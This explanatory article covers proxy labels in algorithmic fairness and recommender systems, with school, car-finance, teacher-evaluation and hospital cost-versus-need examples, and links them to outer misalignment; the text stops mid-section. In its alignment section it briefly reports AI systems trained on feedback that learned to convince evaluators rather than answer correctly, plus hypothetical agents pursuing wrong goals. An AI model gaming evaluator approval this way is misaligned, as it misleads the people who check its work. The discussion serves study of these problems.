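# Proxy labels in algorithmic fairness and recommender systems, and their relation to outer misalignment

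## Targets, proxy labels and outer misalignment

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train a machine learning model to predict when they have no record of what they want to know. A hospital that wants to find the patients with the greatest medical need may instead predict what each patient will cost, because its billing system records cost. A video platform that wants to show people things they will value may predict clicks. The substitution does little harm if cost closely tracks need and clicks closely track value. Where they diverge, a model that predicts its label accurately can still overlook patients who need care or recommend videos that people don't value.

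Fairness researchers, who study how automated decisions treat different groups of people, have documented harm from such substitutions. So have critics of recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, describe a similar failure called outer misalignment, in which the objective developers train a system on differs from what they want from it.

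### Supervised learning and the label

Developers usually build predictive models with supervised learning. They collect past examples, each of which pairs features, the facts available at the time of prediction, with a label, the fact to predict. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a model that estimates whether a hospital patient will survive the next 30 days. The features include age, vital signs and current medications, and the label is whether each past patient survived. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the labels. The model then uses a new patient's features to predict a label that nobody knows yet.

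In the survival example, the label is exactly what the hospital wants to predict. Google's *Datasets*, a guide for developers, calls this a direct label and recommends using one wherever the data contain it. Datasets often lack one. In Google's example, a company wants to mail helmet coupons to bicycle owners but has no record of who owns a bicycle. It has a record of who recently bought one, which is a good but imperfect substitute because some people buy bicycles as gifts.

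The target is what we want to predict, and the proxy label is the recorded stand-in for it. Textbooks often don't distinguish targets from labels. *Dive into Deep Learning*, for example, uses "target" as another name for the label. People who study proxies need to keep the two terms separate. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes $Y^*$ for the unobserved target and $Y$ for the proxy that the model predicts instead. Its examples include loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and a supervisor's reviews as a proxy for job performance.

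Schools face the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of "academic success", which appears in no database, so that institutions use graduation as a stand-in. An invented case with round numbers shows what can go wrong. A school of 1,000 pupils wants to offer tutoring to those who are struggling with their work. It has no record of who is struggling. To find out, teachers would have to assess every pupil, and they might disagree about where struggling begins. The school does record absences. It therefore trains a model on earlier pupils to predict how many days each pupil will miss next term, and offers tutoring to everyone whose predicted absence is above ten days. Suppose that the true position, which nobody at the school can see in full, is this:

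| | Struggling | Not struggling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent more than 10 days | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Absent 10 days or fewer | 100 | 750 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the model predicts every pupil's absences exactly. The school offers tutoring to 150 pupils. Fifty of them do not need it because they kept up with their work at home while they were absent, perhaps through illness or to look after a relative. Another 100 pupils fall behind but get no offer because they come to school every day.

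The usual test of the model, its accuracy, would not reveal this. Accuracy is $P(\hat{Y} = Y)$, the probability that the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ of whether a pupil will miss more than ten days matches the recorded outcome $Y$. Here it is 1. The school cares about $P(\hat{Y} = Y^*)$, the probability that the prediction matches whether the pupil is struggling. That is 0.85, because the model correctly picks out 100 struggling pupils and correctly leaves out 750 who are not struggling, out of 1,000 in total. Even 0.85 makes the model look better than it is, since a rule that offered tutoring to nobody would be right about 800 pupils.

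### Objective functions and Goodhart's law

Training needs a numerical standard of better and worse. The objective function is the mathematical quantity that training, or a ranking system, makes as large or as small as possible. For a model that predicts a number, a common choice is the sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r(x_i) - y_i\right)^2,$$

where $x_i$ stands for the features of example $i$, $r(x_i)$ for the model's prediction and $y_i$ for the label. If a pupil missed 12 days and the model predicted 9, that pupil adds 9 to the sum; a prediction of 11 would add only 1. The learning algorithm changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the total.

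Every term in the sum is about absences, so a larger model or ten more years of school records would bring the predictions closer to the absences. This would help identify struggling pupils only to the extent that absences and struggling are correlated. In the table above, the model already predicts absences perfectly, so all of the remaining error comes from the difference between the label and the target.

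Other systems have different kinds of objectives. A platform may order posts to maximize the expected number of clicks. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, the objective is generally the expected total reward. Developers choose the reward, much as the school chose absences.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, in the sense of a goal. The law describes a change over time, whereas absences in the table were an imperfect sign of struggling even before anyone had a reason to alter them. If parents learned that ten missed days brought free tutoring, some might keep a thriving child at home, and absences would become a less reliable sign.

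### Outer and inner misalignment

The terms outer and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about the possibility that a trained model might itself be an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. Programmers specify the base objective, which the training process uses to select the model. The model would then select its own outputs using a second objective, called the mesa-objective ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). Nobody specifies this second objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

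The base objective can therefore differ from both the programmers' intended goal and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call closing the first gap the outer alignment problem, because it lies between the system and the humans outside it. Closing the second gap is the inner alignment problem, which lies entirely within the system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates outer misalignment. Researchers trained AI systems using feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers, because the training rewarded approval rather than the correctness the researchers wanted.

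Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with a thought experiment. Programmers train an agent to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the programmers cannot tell from the scores which objective the agent has learned. They then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. The agent may walk to the blue doors, or it may competently walk to the red objects instead. If it walks to the red objects, the fault lies in what it learned and not in the reward, because the programmers wanted it to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so.

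Strictly, this definition of the inner problem covers only models that carry out a search of their own. Hubinger and colleagues contrast these with a bottle cap, which someone designed to keep water in a bottle but which doesn't search for ways to do so. The school's model is presumably like the bottle cap, since it only turns a pupil's features into a number of days. Its objective can still be the wrong one, because the outer gap does not depend on what happens inside the model. Many writers now also use a looser notion of the inner failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for when a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training data, whether or not it searches. In the report's example, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

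Outer and inner misalignment are harder to separate than these examples suggest. According to the entry on outer alignment at LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, both failures can occur together, and experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a forum discussion, attributes part of the difficulty to narrow systems, those built for one task. Suppose that developers reward a question-answering system for correct answers, and it kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy questions. The failure could be blamed on the reward, which included no penalty for kidnapping, or equally well on the system for generalizing badly from a reward that was sensible for answering questions. Models that predict cost or clicks are also narrow systems, so the same ambiguity matters for them. The forum discussion proposes deciding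 beforehand how much of the work the reward function has to do and how much is left to the training process.

Writers also differ on how bad an outcome has to be to count as outer misalignment. One contributor to the same discussion treats outer misalignment as a threat model in which faulty reward signals lead to catastrophe. The 2019 definition sets no such threshold, and neither does the broader idea of misalignment as having an undesirable goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned under this broader idea.

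### The people who study proxies

Fairness researchers include computer scientists, legal scholars and social scientists. They examine automated decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, bail and medical care, and ask whether some groups fare worse without good reason. The field grew quickly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) report in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that thousands of related papers appeared during their last five years of writing the book. The field is part of AI ethics, a wider community that studies the social effects of deployed systems and centers on two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

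Proxy labels concern these researchers because the errors may affect some groups more than others. Suppose half of the school's 200 struggling pupils live far away and depend on an unreliable bus. Of these 100 pupils, 80 miss more than ten days, compared with 20 of the 100 who live nearby. A model that predicts absences perfectly would then find 80% of the struggling pupils who live far away but only 20% of those who live nearby. Label error that differs systematically between groups is called label bias. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a literature on the consequences of training and evaluating algorithms on proxy outcomes. The best-known case in that literature is an algorithm that predicted healthcare cost in place of medical need.

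Critics of recommender systems are a looser group. They include engineers and computer scientists who build ranking systems and look for better signals to rank by, as well as journalists, campaigners, legal scholars and former platform employees. They all object that platforms rank by engagement, meaning behavior recorded in normal use such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, when they ought to serve user welfare. The meaning of welfare is disputed. It may be what users would choose on reflection, or what is good for them by some outside standard. These criticisms overlap somewhat with fairness research. Barocas and colleagues call targeted advertising and content recommendation "both of questionable value to society", and Guerdan and colleagues cite work on whether recommender systems measure what they are supposed to measure.

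Alignment researchers give much of their attention to systems more capable than present ones. They worry about proxies chiefly because of what a capable system might do in pursuit of them. The LessWrong entry connects outer alignment to Goodhart's law because a goal that looks well specified to humans may have consequences they did not foresee once a system optimizes it hard enough. It adds that conveying the full intention behind a request would mean conveying all of human values, which people themselves do not understand well.

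The school's absence records and the evaluators' approval look similar because in both cases people trained a system on something they could record, but wanted something else. How do such proxies fail in practice, and how much harm have researchers measured? Are the failures in hospitals, on platforms and in alignment experiments one problem, or do they only fit the same description? Who noticed it, when, and did they learn of it from one another? If these groups were working on similar problems, why did AI ethics and alignment research have so little to do with each other?

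## How a broad aim becomes a recorded label

The school in the earlier example began with the broad aim of helping struggling pupils. It looked for something a model could predict, checked what its records contained and chose the absences column as the label. It then judged the model by how well it predicted absences. Turning a broad aim into a variable that a model can predict from the available data is called problem formulation.

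An employer goes through much the same steps when it wants a model to find good salespeople. It may decide that a good salesperson is a personable one, but it has never measured how personable its staff are and might not know how to. It has their sales figures, so it trains a model to predict applicants' sales. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this example to argue that most ethical assessments begin too late, examining the finished model for discrimination without questioning the choice of what it should predict.

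### A case from car finance

To see how people make that decision, one of the two authors worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. The research produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. Its central case is a subsidiary, given the pseudonym CarCorp, that collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores or little credit history. CarCorp sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

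Staff had not settled what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. Everyone agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could arrange finance for the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so someone turned away by one might get a loan through another. The team therefore planned to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person.

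To do this, it needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which people they had approved, because they had little to gain by reporting it. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information. They advised the company to start collecting it, and in the meantime both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

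Credit scores seemed promising, since dealers relied on them and analysts had found that the scores improved predictions of who could get finance. But US law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent to a company that did not lend. CarCorp had only approximate ranges from other firms, for about a tenth of its leads. The team wondered whether a model could predict the ranges for everyone else, but the firms divided the scores differently. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Business analysts then pointed out that, according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting finance. The team could now sort most of the ranges into two classes, and the label became whether a person's score was above 500.

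The team settled on credit scores because it could not get dealers' decisions, and on a threshold of 500 partly because two classes were easier to build from mismatched ranges. Many people scored between 476 and 525, on both sides of the threshold, and the models separated them little better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether they would help, and it decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

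Under the matching plan, a person with a credit score of 480 might still have reached a dealer who had financed similar people before, but under the threshold, that person might never have reached any dealer. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would also have reproduced any bias in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. The team did not explicitly debate either point. By the end, one analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another, and no longer mentioned the original difficulty of defining a good lead.

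CarCorp is a single project. The researchers chose it because problem formulation was especially visible there, though they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the same company. The project produced no working model, so it offers evidence of how people choose labels but none of the harm that labels do.

### Target variables in discrimination law

Lawyers had already seen that this choice could matter. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) examined data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets, under Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination. Data miners call the quantity to predict the target variable, and its possible values, such as "good" and "not good", class labels. The terms are confusing here because a target variable must appear in the data, so it is often already a proxy label.

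The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) show that a company could define its ideal customer as the person most likely to click on an advertisement, the person most likely to buy, the one who will stay with the company for years, or the one who will bring in the most profit. These would often be different people. According to the slides, the choice of definition can matter far more than the model's accuracy.

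According to the legal account that Passi and Barocas summarize, an employer's choice of which quality to predict can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it to. The employer may pick a quality that is less common in that group when another would have served the business equally well. The employer's records may measure the quality less accurately for the group, as arrest records do for crime. Or the available features may predict the quality less well for some people than for others.

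US law deals with these problems unevenly. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the federal employment commission, Barocas and Selbst explain that an employer can defend a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer who predicts a trait with little bearing on the job may therefore be liable for choosing it. But if the trait does matter, a model that predicts it accurately is hard to challenge, because its accuracy is treated as evidence that the practice is justified. Barocas and Selbst conclude that Title VII "would appear to bless" such models, even when the patterns they find reflect past prejudice. For example, if managers have underrated their disabled staff for years, a model that accurately predicts managers' ratings will also underrate disabled applicants,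 and the employer can cite that accuracy to defend using it.

### What an accuracy score hides

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training, but the labels on those examples come from the same records as the training labels. If managers' ratings are biased in the training data, they are biased in the test data too, and the model scores well for reproducing the bias.

A precise statement needs the target $Y^*$, the proxy label $Y$ and one new symbol, $G$, for the group a person belongs to. In the school example, $Y^*$ is 1 if a pupil is struggling and 0 if not, and $Y$ is 1 if the pupil misses more than ten days and 0 if not. $G$ is whether the pupil lives far away or nearby. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 pupils live far away, and that the pupils divide up as follows:

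| Group | Days absent | Struggling | Not struggling | Share struggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | More than 10 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Far away | 10 or fewer | 20 | 280 | 7% |
| Nearby | More than 10 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Nearby | 10 or fewer | 80 | 470 | 15% |

A model that predicts every pupil's absences correctly makes no errors in either group, so it passes any fairness test that compares the groups' errors in predicting $Y$. The last column gives $E[Y^* \mid Y, G]$, the average value of the target among pupils with the same label and group. Among pupils who share the label of missing more than ten days, this average is 0.8 for those who live far away and 0.4 for those who live nearby.

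Real models are imperfect, and usually produce a probability $r$ instead of a certain answer. Suppose the probabilities are equally trustworthy for both groups: of the pupils given a 60% chance of missing more than ten days, 60% in each group do so. If the score $R$ tells us nothing more about struggling once we know a pupil's absences and group, then

$$E[Y^* \mid R=r, G=g] = r\,E[Y^* \mid Y=1, G=g] + (1-r)\,E[Y^* \mid Y=0, G=g].$$

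With $r = 0.6$, this comes to 0.51 for pupils who live far away and 0.30 for those who live nearby. Two pupils with the same score would get the same priority for tutoring, although one is much more likely to need it.

Some of the difference would remain even if absences were an equally good sign of struggling in both groups. Suppose that half of all struggling pupils and one in sixteen of the rest missed more than ten days, wherever they lived. Among the absent pupils, 73% of those who live far away would be struggling, compared with 62% of those nearby, because struggling is more common in the first group. A gap in $E[Y^* \mid Y, G]$ is therefore a reason to investigate a label, but it does not show by itself that the label records one group less accurately.

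The school cannot calculate any of this from its own records, because they do not contain $Y^*$. It would have to assess a sample of pupils or find some other evidence about what absences measure.

### Testing what a label measures

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied social scientists' methods for doing this to algorithmic fairness. They call the unobservable thing a construct and the way of measuring it an operationalization. They argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from mismatches between the two. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct.

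One of their examples is teacher effectiveness. Many US school districts have used "value-added" models, which estimate it from changes in pupils' test scores. In simplified form, a widely used model called EVAAS assumes that a pupil's score is

$$y = \mu + \sum_t w_t \tau_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the state or district, $\tau_t$ is the effect of teacher $t$ on the pupil, and $w_t$ is that teacher's share of the pupil's instruction. The sum includes earlier teachers as well as current ones. The table puts value-added scores through the main tests, using evidence that Jacobs and Wallach collected.

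| Test | Question | Value-added scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed? | A respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Some do, but a swing of that size does not. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else? | It covers only test results, and it assumes that teachers' effects simply add up. |
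| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up other constructs? | Teachers scored consistently lower at schools with more non-white or poorer pupils. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? | Districts fired teachers with low scores, schools manipulated scores, and some teachers taught to the test. |

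Measurements can also be tested for predictive validity and hypothesis validity. A measure has predictive validity if it helps to predict related facts that its makers did not build into it, as height helps to predict weight. Accuracy on held-out data is different, because it shows only that a model can predict more of the same label. A measure has hypothesis validity if its measurements support well-founded ideas about the construct. Scores that swing from 6 to 96 are unlikely to do this.

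The evidence in the table varies in strength. The two individual teachers come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and two striking cases can't establish how common such errors are. The lower scores at certain schools are a systematic pattern. Jacobs and Wallach discuss this pattern as a consequence of using the scores, but it is also relevant to whether the scores measure something besides teaching. Better teachers might happen to avoid those schools, but Jacobs and Wallach think the scores are far more likely to reflect social inequality.

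Researchers have since applied these ideas to generative AI, where developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. The grade is a proxy for the answer's quality, so it can fail in the same ways as a label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine these judges. It separates random errors, which make a judge unreliable, from systematic errors, which make its grades invalid. A judge that always gave the same answer the same grade would be reliable, but its grades could still be invalid if it graded long answers higher than correct ones.

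*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which developers often evaluate with automated multi-stage pipelines, and models how validity failures at different stages compound. It cites findings by Meimandi and colleagues that agent evaluations systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. It reports that construct validity has nevertheless received little attention in AI evaluation practice.

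### How past decisions distort the label

Labels can mislead because they measure the wrong thing, as absences and test scores can, or because of what an organization did while collecting the data. Guerdan and colleagues cover both problems in one framework, which identifies five sources of "target variable bias."

*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the target and the label. An employer who predicts managers' reviews instead of job performance will have this problem if managers favor people like themselves.

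*Intervention effects* arise when past decisions changed the outcome. Suppose the school has tutored its weakest pupils for years, and most of them passed. A model trained on those records may learn that such pupils are at low risk and recommend no tutoring for them. The school needs to know what would happen to a pupil without help, but for tutored pupils it has only a record of what happened with help.

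*Selective labels* occur when an organization sees an outcome only after making a particular decision. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it has no label for those it refused.

*Selection bias* arises when facts about people influenced those earlier decisions, so that the records overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others. If the bank refused most applicants from one neighborhood, a model will have few examples from which to learn who repays there. Selection bias also affects tests of the model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a lending study in which the gaps between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

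*Confounding* arises when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A loan officer may have approved some applicants with poor records because they said in person that they had just found steady work. If those applicants repaid, the model may predict that other people with equally poor records will repay too. Statistical methods can correct for differences that appear in the data, but they cannot fully correct for unrecorded ones, such as the applicants' new jobs.

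Measurement error can affect any label. The other problems arise only when the decision can affect the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it. This is usual in lending, medicine and social work, but laboratory studies often avoid it. In one experiment, an algorithm helped people estimate how many jellybeans were in a picture, and their estimates could not change the number.

To see how common these simplifications are, Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use predictive models to make decisions. In 66 of them (about 92%), the researchers treated the label as identical to the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Only one experiment, on detecting toxic comments, examined measurement error. None varied intervention effects or studied several sources of bias together. The simple designs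 can still answer questions about perception or responses to advice, but they are weak evidence that a model will improve decisions in a hospital or welfare office, where the label may be wrong.

### Choosing between imperfect proxies

One objection is that every label is imperfect. A school cannot observe its pupils' minds directly, and a model has to predict something that somebody recorded. If every proxy would fail some test of validity, one failure does not show that the school should have done anything differently. Passi and Barocas agree that translations from aims into data are "always imperfect", and they do not blame CarCorp's team for failing to find a perfect one.

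Coston and colleagues also accept that perfect alignment between target and label is generally impossible, but they reply that the degree of misalignment still matters and that people can compare candidate labels before building anything. Under their proposed procedure, an organization first describes the decision and its objectives. To test construct validity, it then considers what it would ask an oracle that knew the future. A child welfare office deciding which reports of abuse to investigate might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The office then lists the outcomes it records and considers how each differs from the oracle's answer.

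One candidate is whether someone reports the family again. The office has this information for every family, investigated or not. However, people may report a family when no harm has occurred, or fail to report one when it has. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of color, regardless of the true risk. Another candidate is whether the authorities later remove the child from home. The office observes this only for reports that it investigates, so using it as the label introduces the selective labels problem.

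Evidence from outside the office's records can help decide between them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers tested a model that predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and found that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. They argued that removal was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which developers train a model on one proxy and test it against others.

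Such a check gives a label real but limited support. Hospital visits would miss neglect that leaves no injury, and a correlation across all children does not show that the label means the same thing for every group. Two proxies may also agree because they share a flaw. Guerdan and colleagues therefore also suggest calculating how much error in a label would overturn a conclusion about the model.

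Comparing labels also requires having an alternative. CarCorp's team knew that dealers' decisions would have been closer to its aim than credit scores, but it did not have data on those decisions. Coston and colleagues designed their questions to help an organization decide whether to build a model at all, so in a case like this the answer may be to collect better data first or to abandon the project. Their proposal is still an outline, and they leave the detailed questions to later work with the people who would have to answer them.

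## Healthcare cost as a measure of medical need

CarCorp's team had no record of the dealers' decisions it cared about, so it could not compare them with credit scores. A large American academic hospital had its patients' bills, which a widely used commercial algorithm was designed to predict, as well as their diagnoses and laboratory results. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used these records to measure how far cost diverged from medical need.

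The hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a high-risk care management program. Such programs give people with complex health problems extra help, including dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Because the programs are expensive, hospitals and insurers rely on risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, algorithms like this one score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

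### How the hospital selected patients

The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The data included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the algorithm's developers deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw more information about them and considered whether to enroll them.

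The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White without another race or ethnicity, from 2013 to 2015. All had commercial insurance or Medicare, the public program mainly for older people. For each patient and year, the researchers compared the risk score with the patient's later healthcare costs and with how ill the patient was. They measured illness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, but also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests.

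They then checked whether Black and White patients with the same score $R$ had the same average cost and the same average health. In the notation of the school example, cost is the label $Y$, need is the target $Y^*$, and $G$ is now the patient's race.

When $Y$ was cost, $E[Y \mid R, G]$ was about the same for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged \$5,147 for Black patients and \$4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were \$35,541 and \$34,059. An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with actual costs would have found little wrong.

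At every level of the score, Black patients were in worse health than White patients. At the 97th percentile, where selection became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality and the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference. These are extrapolations, since the researchers did not count deaths at the hospital.

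### Why accurate cost prediction misjudged need

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less on average. An invented case shows what this does to a ranking by cost. Suppose that a patient with $n$ conditions has an expected cost of

$$E[Y \mid Y^* = n, G = g] = a + bn - d_g,$$

where $a$ is a basic cost, $b$ is the extra cost of each condition, and $d_g$ is 0 for White patients and $d$ for Black patients. A Black and a White patient then have the same expected cost when the Black patient has $d/b$ more conditions. Let $a$ be \$2,000, and let $b$ and $d$ both be \$1,800. A White patient with three conditions has an expected cost of \$7,400, and so does a Black patient with four. If the program admits everyone expected to cost at least \$7,400, White patients qualify with three conditions and Black patients with four.

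As with the school's absences, a more accurate model would not narrow this gap. Leaving out race would not help either, because the claims data record last year's visits, and a patient who saw few specialists last year will probably see few next year.

Across the whole sample, Black patients had more active conditions on average than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) and also cost more (\$8,442 against \$7,540). They cost more because they were sicker, but the difference in cost was smaller than their illnesses would suggest. Someone who looked only at average spending could miss this shortfall and conclude that the health system was spending more on the group with greater need, as it should.

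The school example showed that people with the same label can differ in need between groups simply because need is more common in one group. The \$1,801 figure is stronger evidence against the label because it compares the label between groups at the same level of need. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) makes this comparison part of a formal definition. When the target helps to cause the label, as illness helps to cause spending, the paper treats the label as unbiased if it is independent of group among people with the same value of the target ($Y \perp G \mid Y^*$). Cost fails this test if the number of chronic conditions is a fair measure of need.

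That measure is rough because it gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference in cost fell to \$1,144. The count also depends on diagnoses, which people get by seeing a doctor. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis, the count would understate their illness, and the true gap in spending would be larger than the measured one.

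Mhasawade and colleagues add that attempts to improve fairness can backfire when the label is biased. Developers sometimes build a separate model for each group so that predictions are equally good for everyone. If the models predict cost, each can capture its group's usual spending more precisely, including the lower spending on Black patients who are just as ill as white patients.

The study's data do not show why the health system spent less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on two possible explanations. Poorer patients can find it harder to get care, even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. Race may also affect how patients and doctors interact. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with Black doctors were significantly more likely to take up recommended preventive care. In the study's data, Black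 patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with a lack of early treatment but does not prove it.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who co-wrote the study, later addressed the general problem in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). They argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

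### Changing the label

To find out how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in the label they predicted. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing. The three labels were total cost, avoidable cost (defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions active during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

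| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict. When the label was chronic conditions instead of total cost, the highest-risk group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, and its share of all chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%. The Black share of the group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar, and the performance differences are small in percentage points. In relative terms, though, the group selected using chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of the spending and two-fifths more of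 the chronic conditions.

Most accounts of the study quote a larger effect, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the commercial algorithm's 97th percentile. This comes from a simulation that did not use a new label. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They chose the swaps using information about how ill the patients turned out to be, which no hospital has when it assigns places. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a better label would achieve.

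A hospital that has only cost records to train on can still change which features its model uses. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on synthetic patient records released by the 2019 researchers. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including race, age, sex and past spending. The other left out demographics and past spending and used only the 128 features that described the patient's current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

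This runs against the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information can do harm when the label is a proxy. Let $Z$ be a feature that a developer might add, and let $X$ be the features already in the model. If the prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out gives better predictions of the target whenever

$$\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)].$$

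This means that, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature goes up with the label but down with the target, or the reverse. It is also better to leave out a feature that affects the prediction but has no such correlation with the target. For example, if two patients have the same current illnesses but one had much higher bills last year, that patient will probably have higher bills next year too, but may be no sicker and just have easier access to specialists. The developer can calculate the correlation with the label from the records, but must judge the correlation with the target if there is no measure of need.

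Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) proposes a metric, AEq, that compares how learnable the data are for different groups. Among the patients at highest predicted risk, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this metric when the label was total cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not significantly different from zero for these patients, but it was still significant for lower-risk patients. The metric therefore supports the new label only for the patients most likely to get a place in the program.

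### Doctors' decisions and the manufacturer's response

The hospital did not leave every decision to the algorithm, but doctors corrected very little when scores understated how sick patients were. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing the same number of patients at random from each percentile of the score would have made the figure 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference ($P = 0.83$). Choosing the patients in each percentile with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

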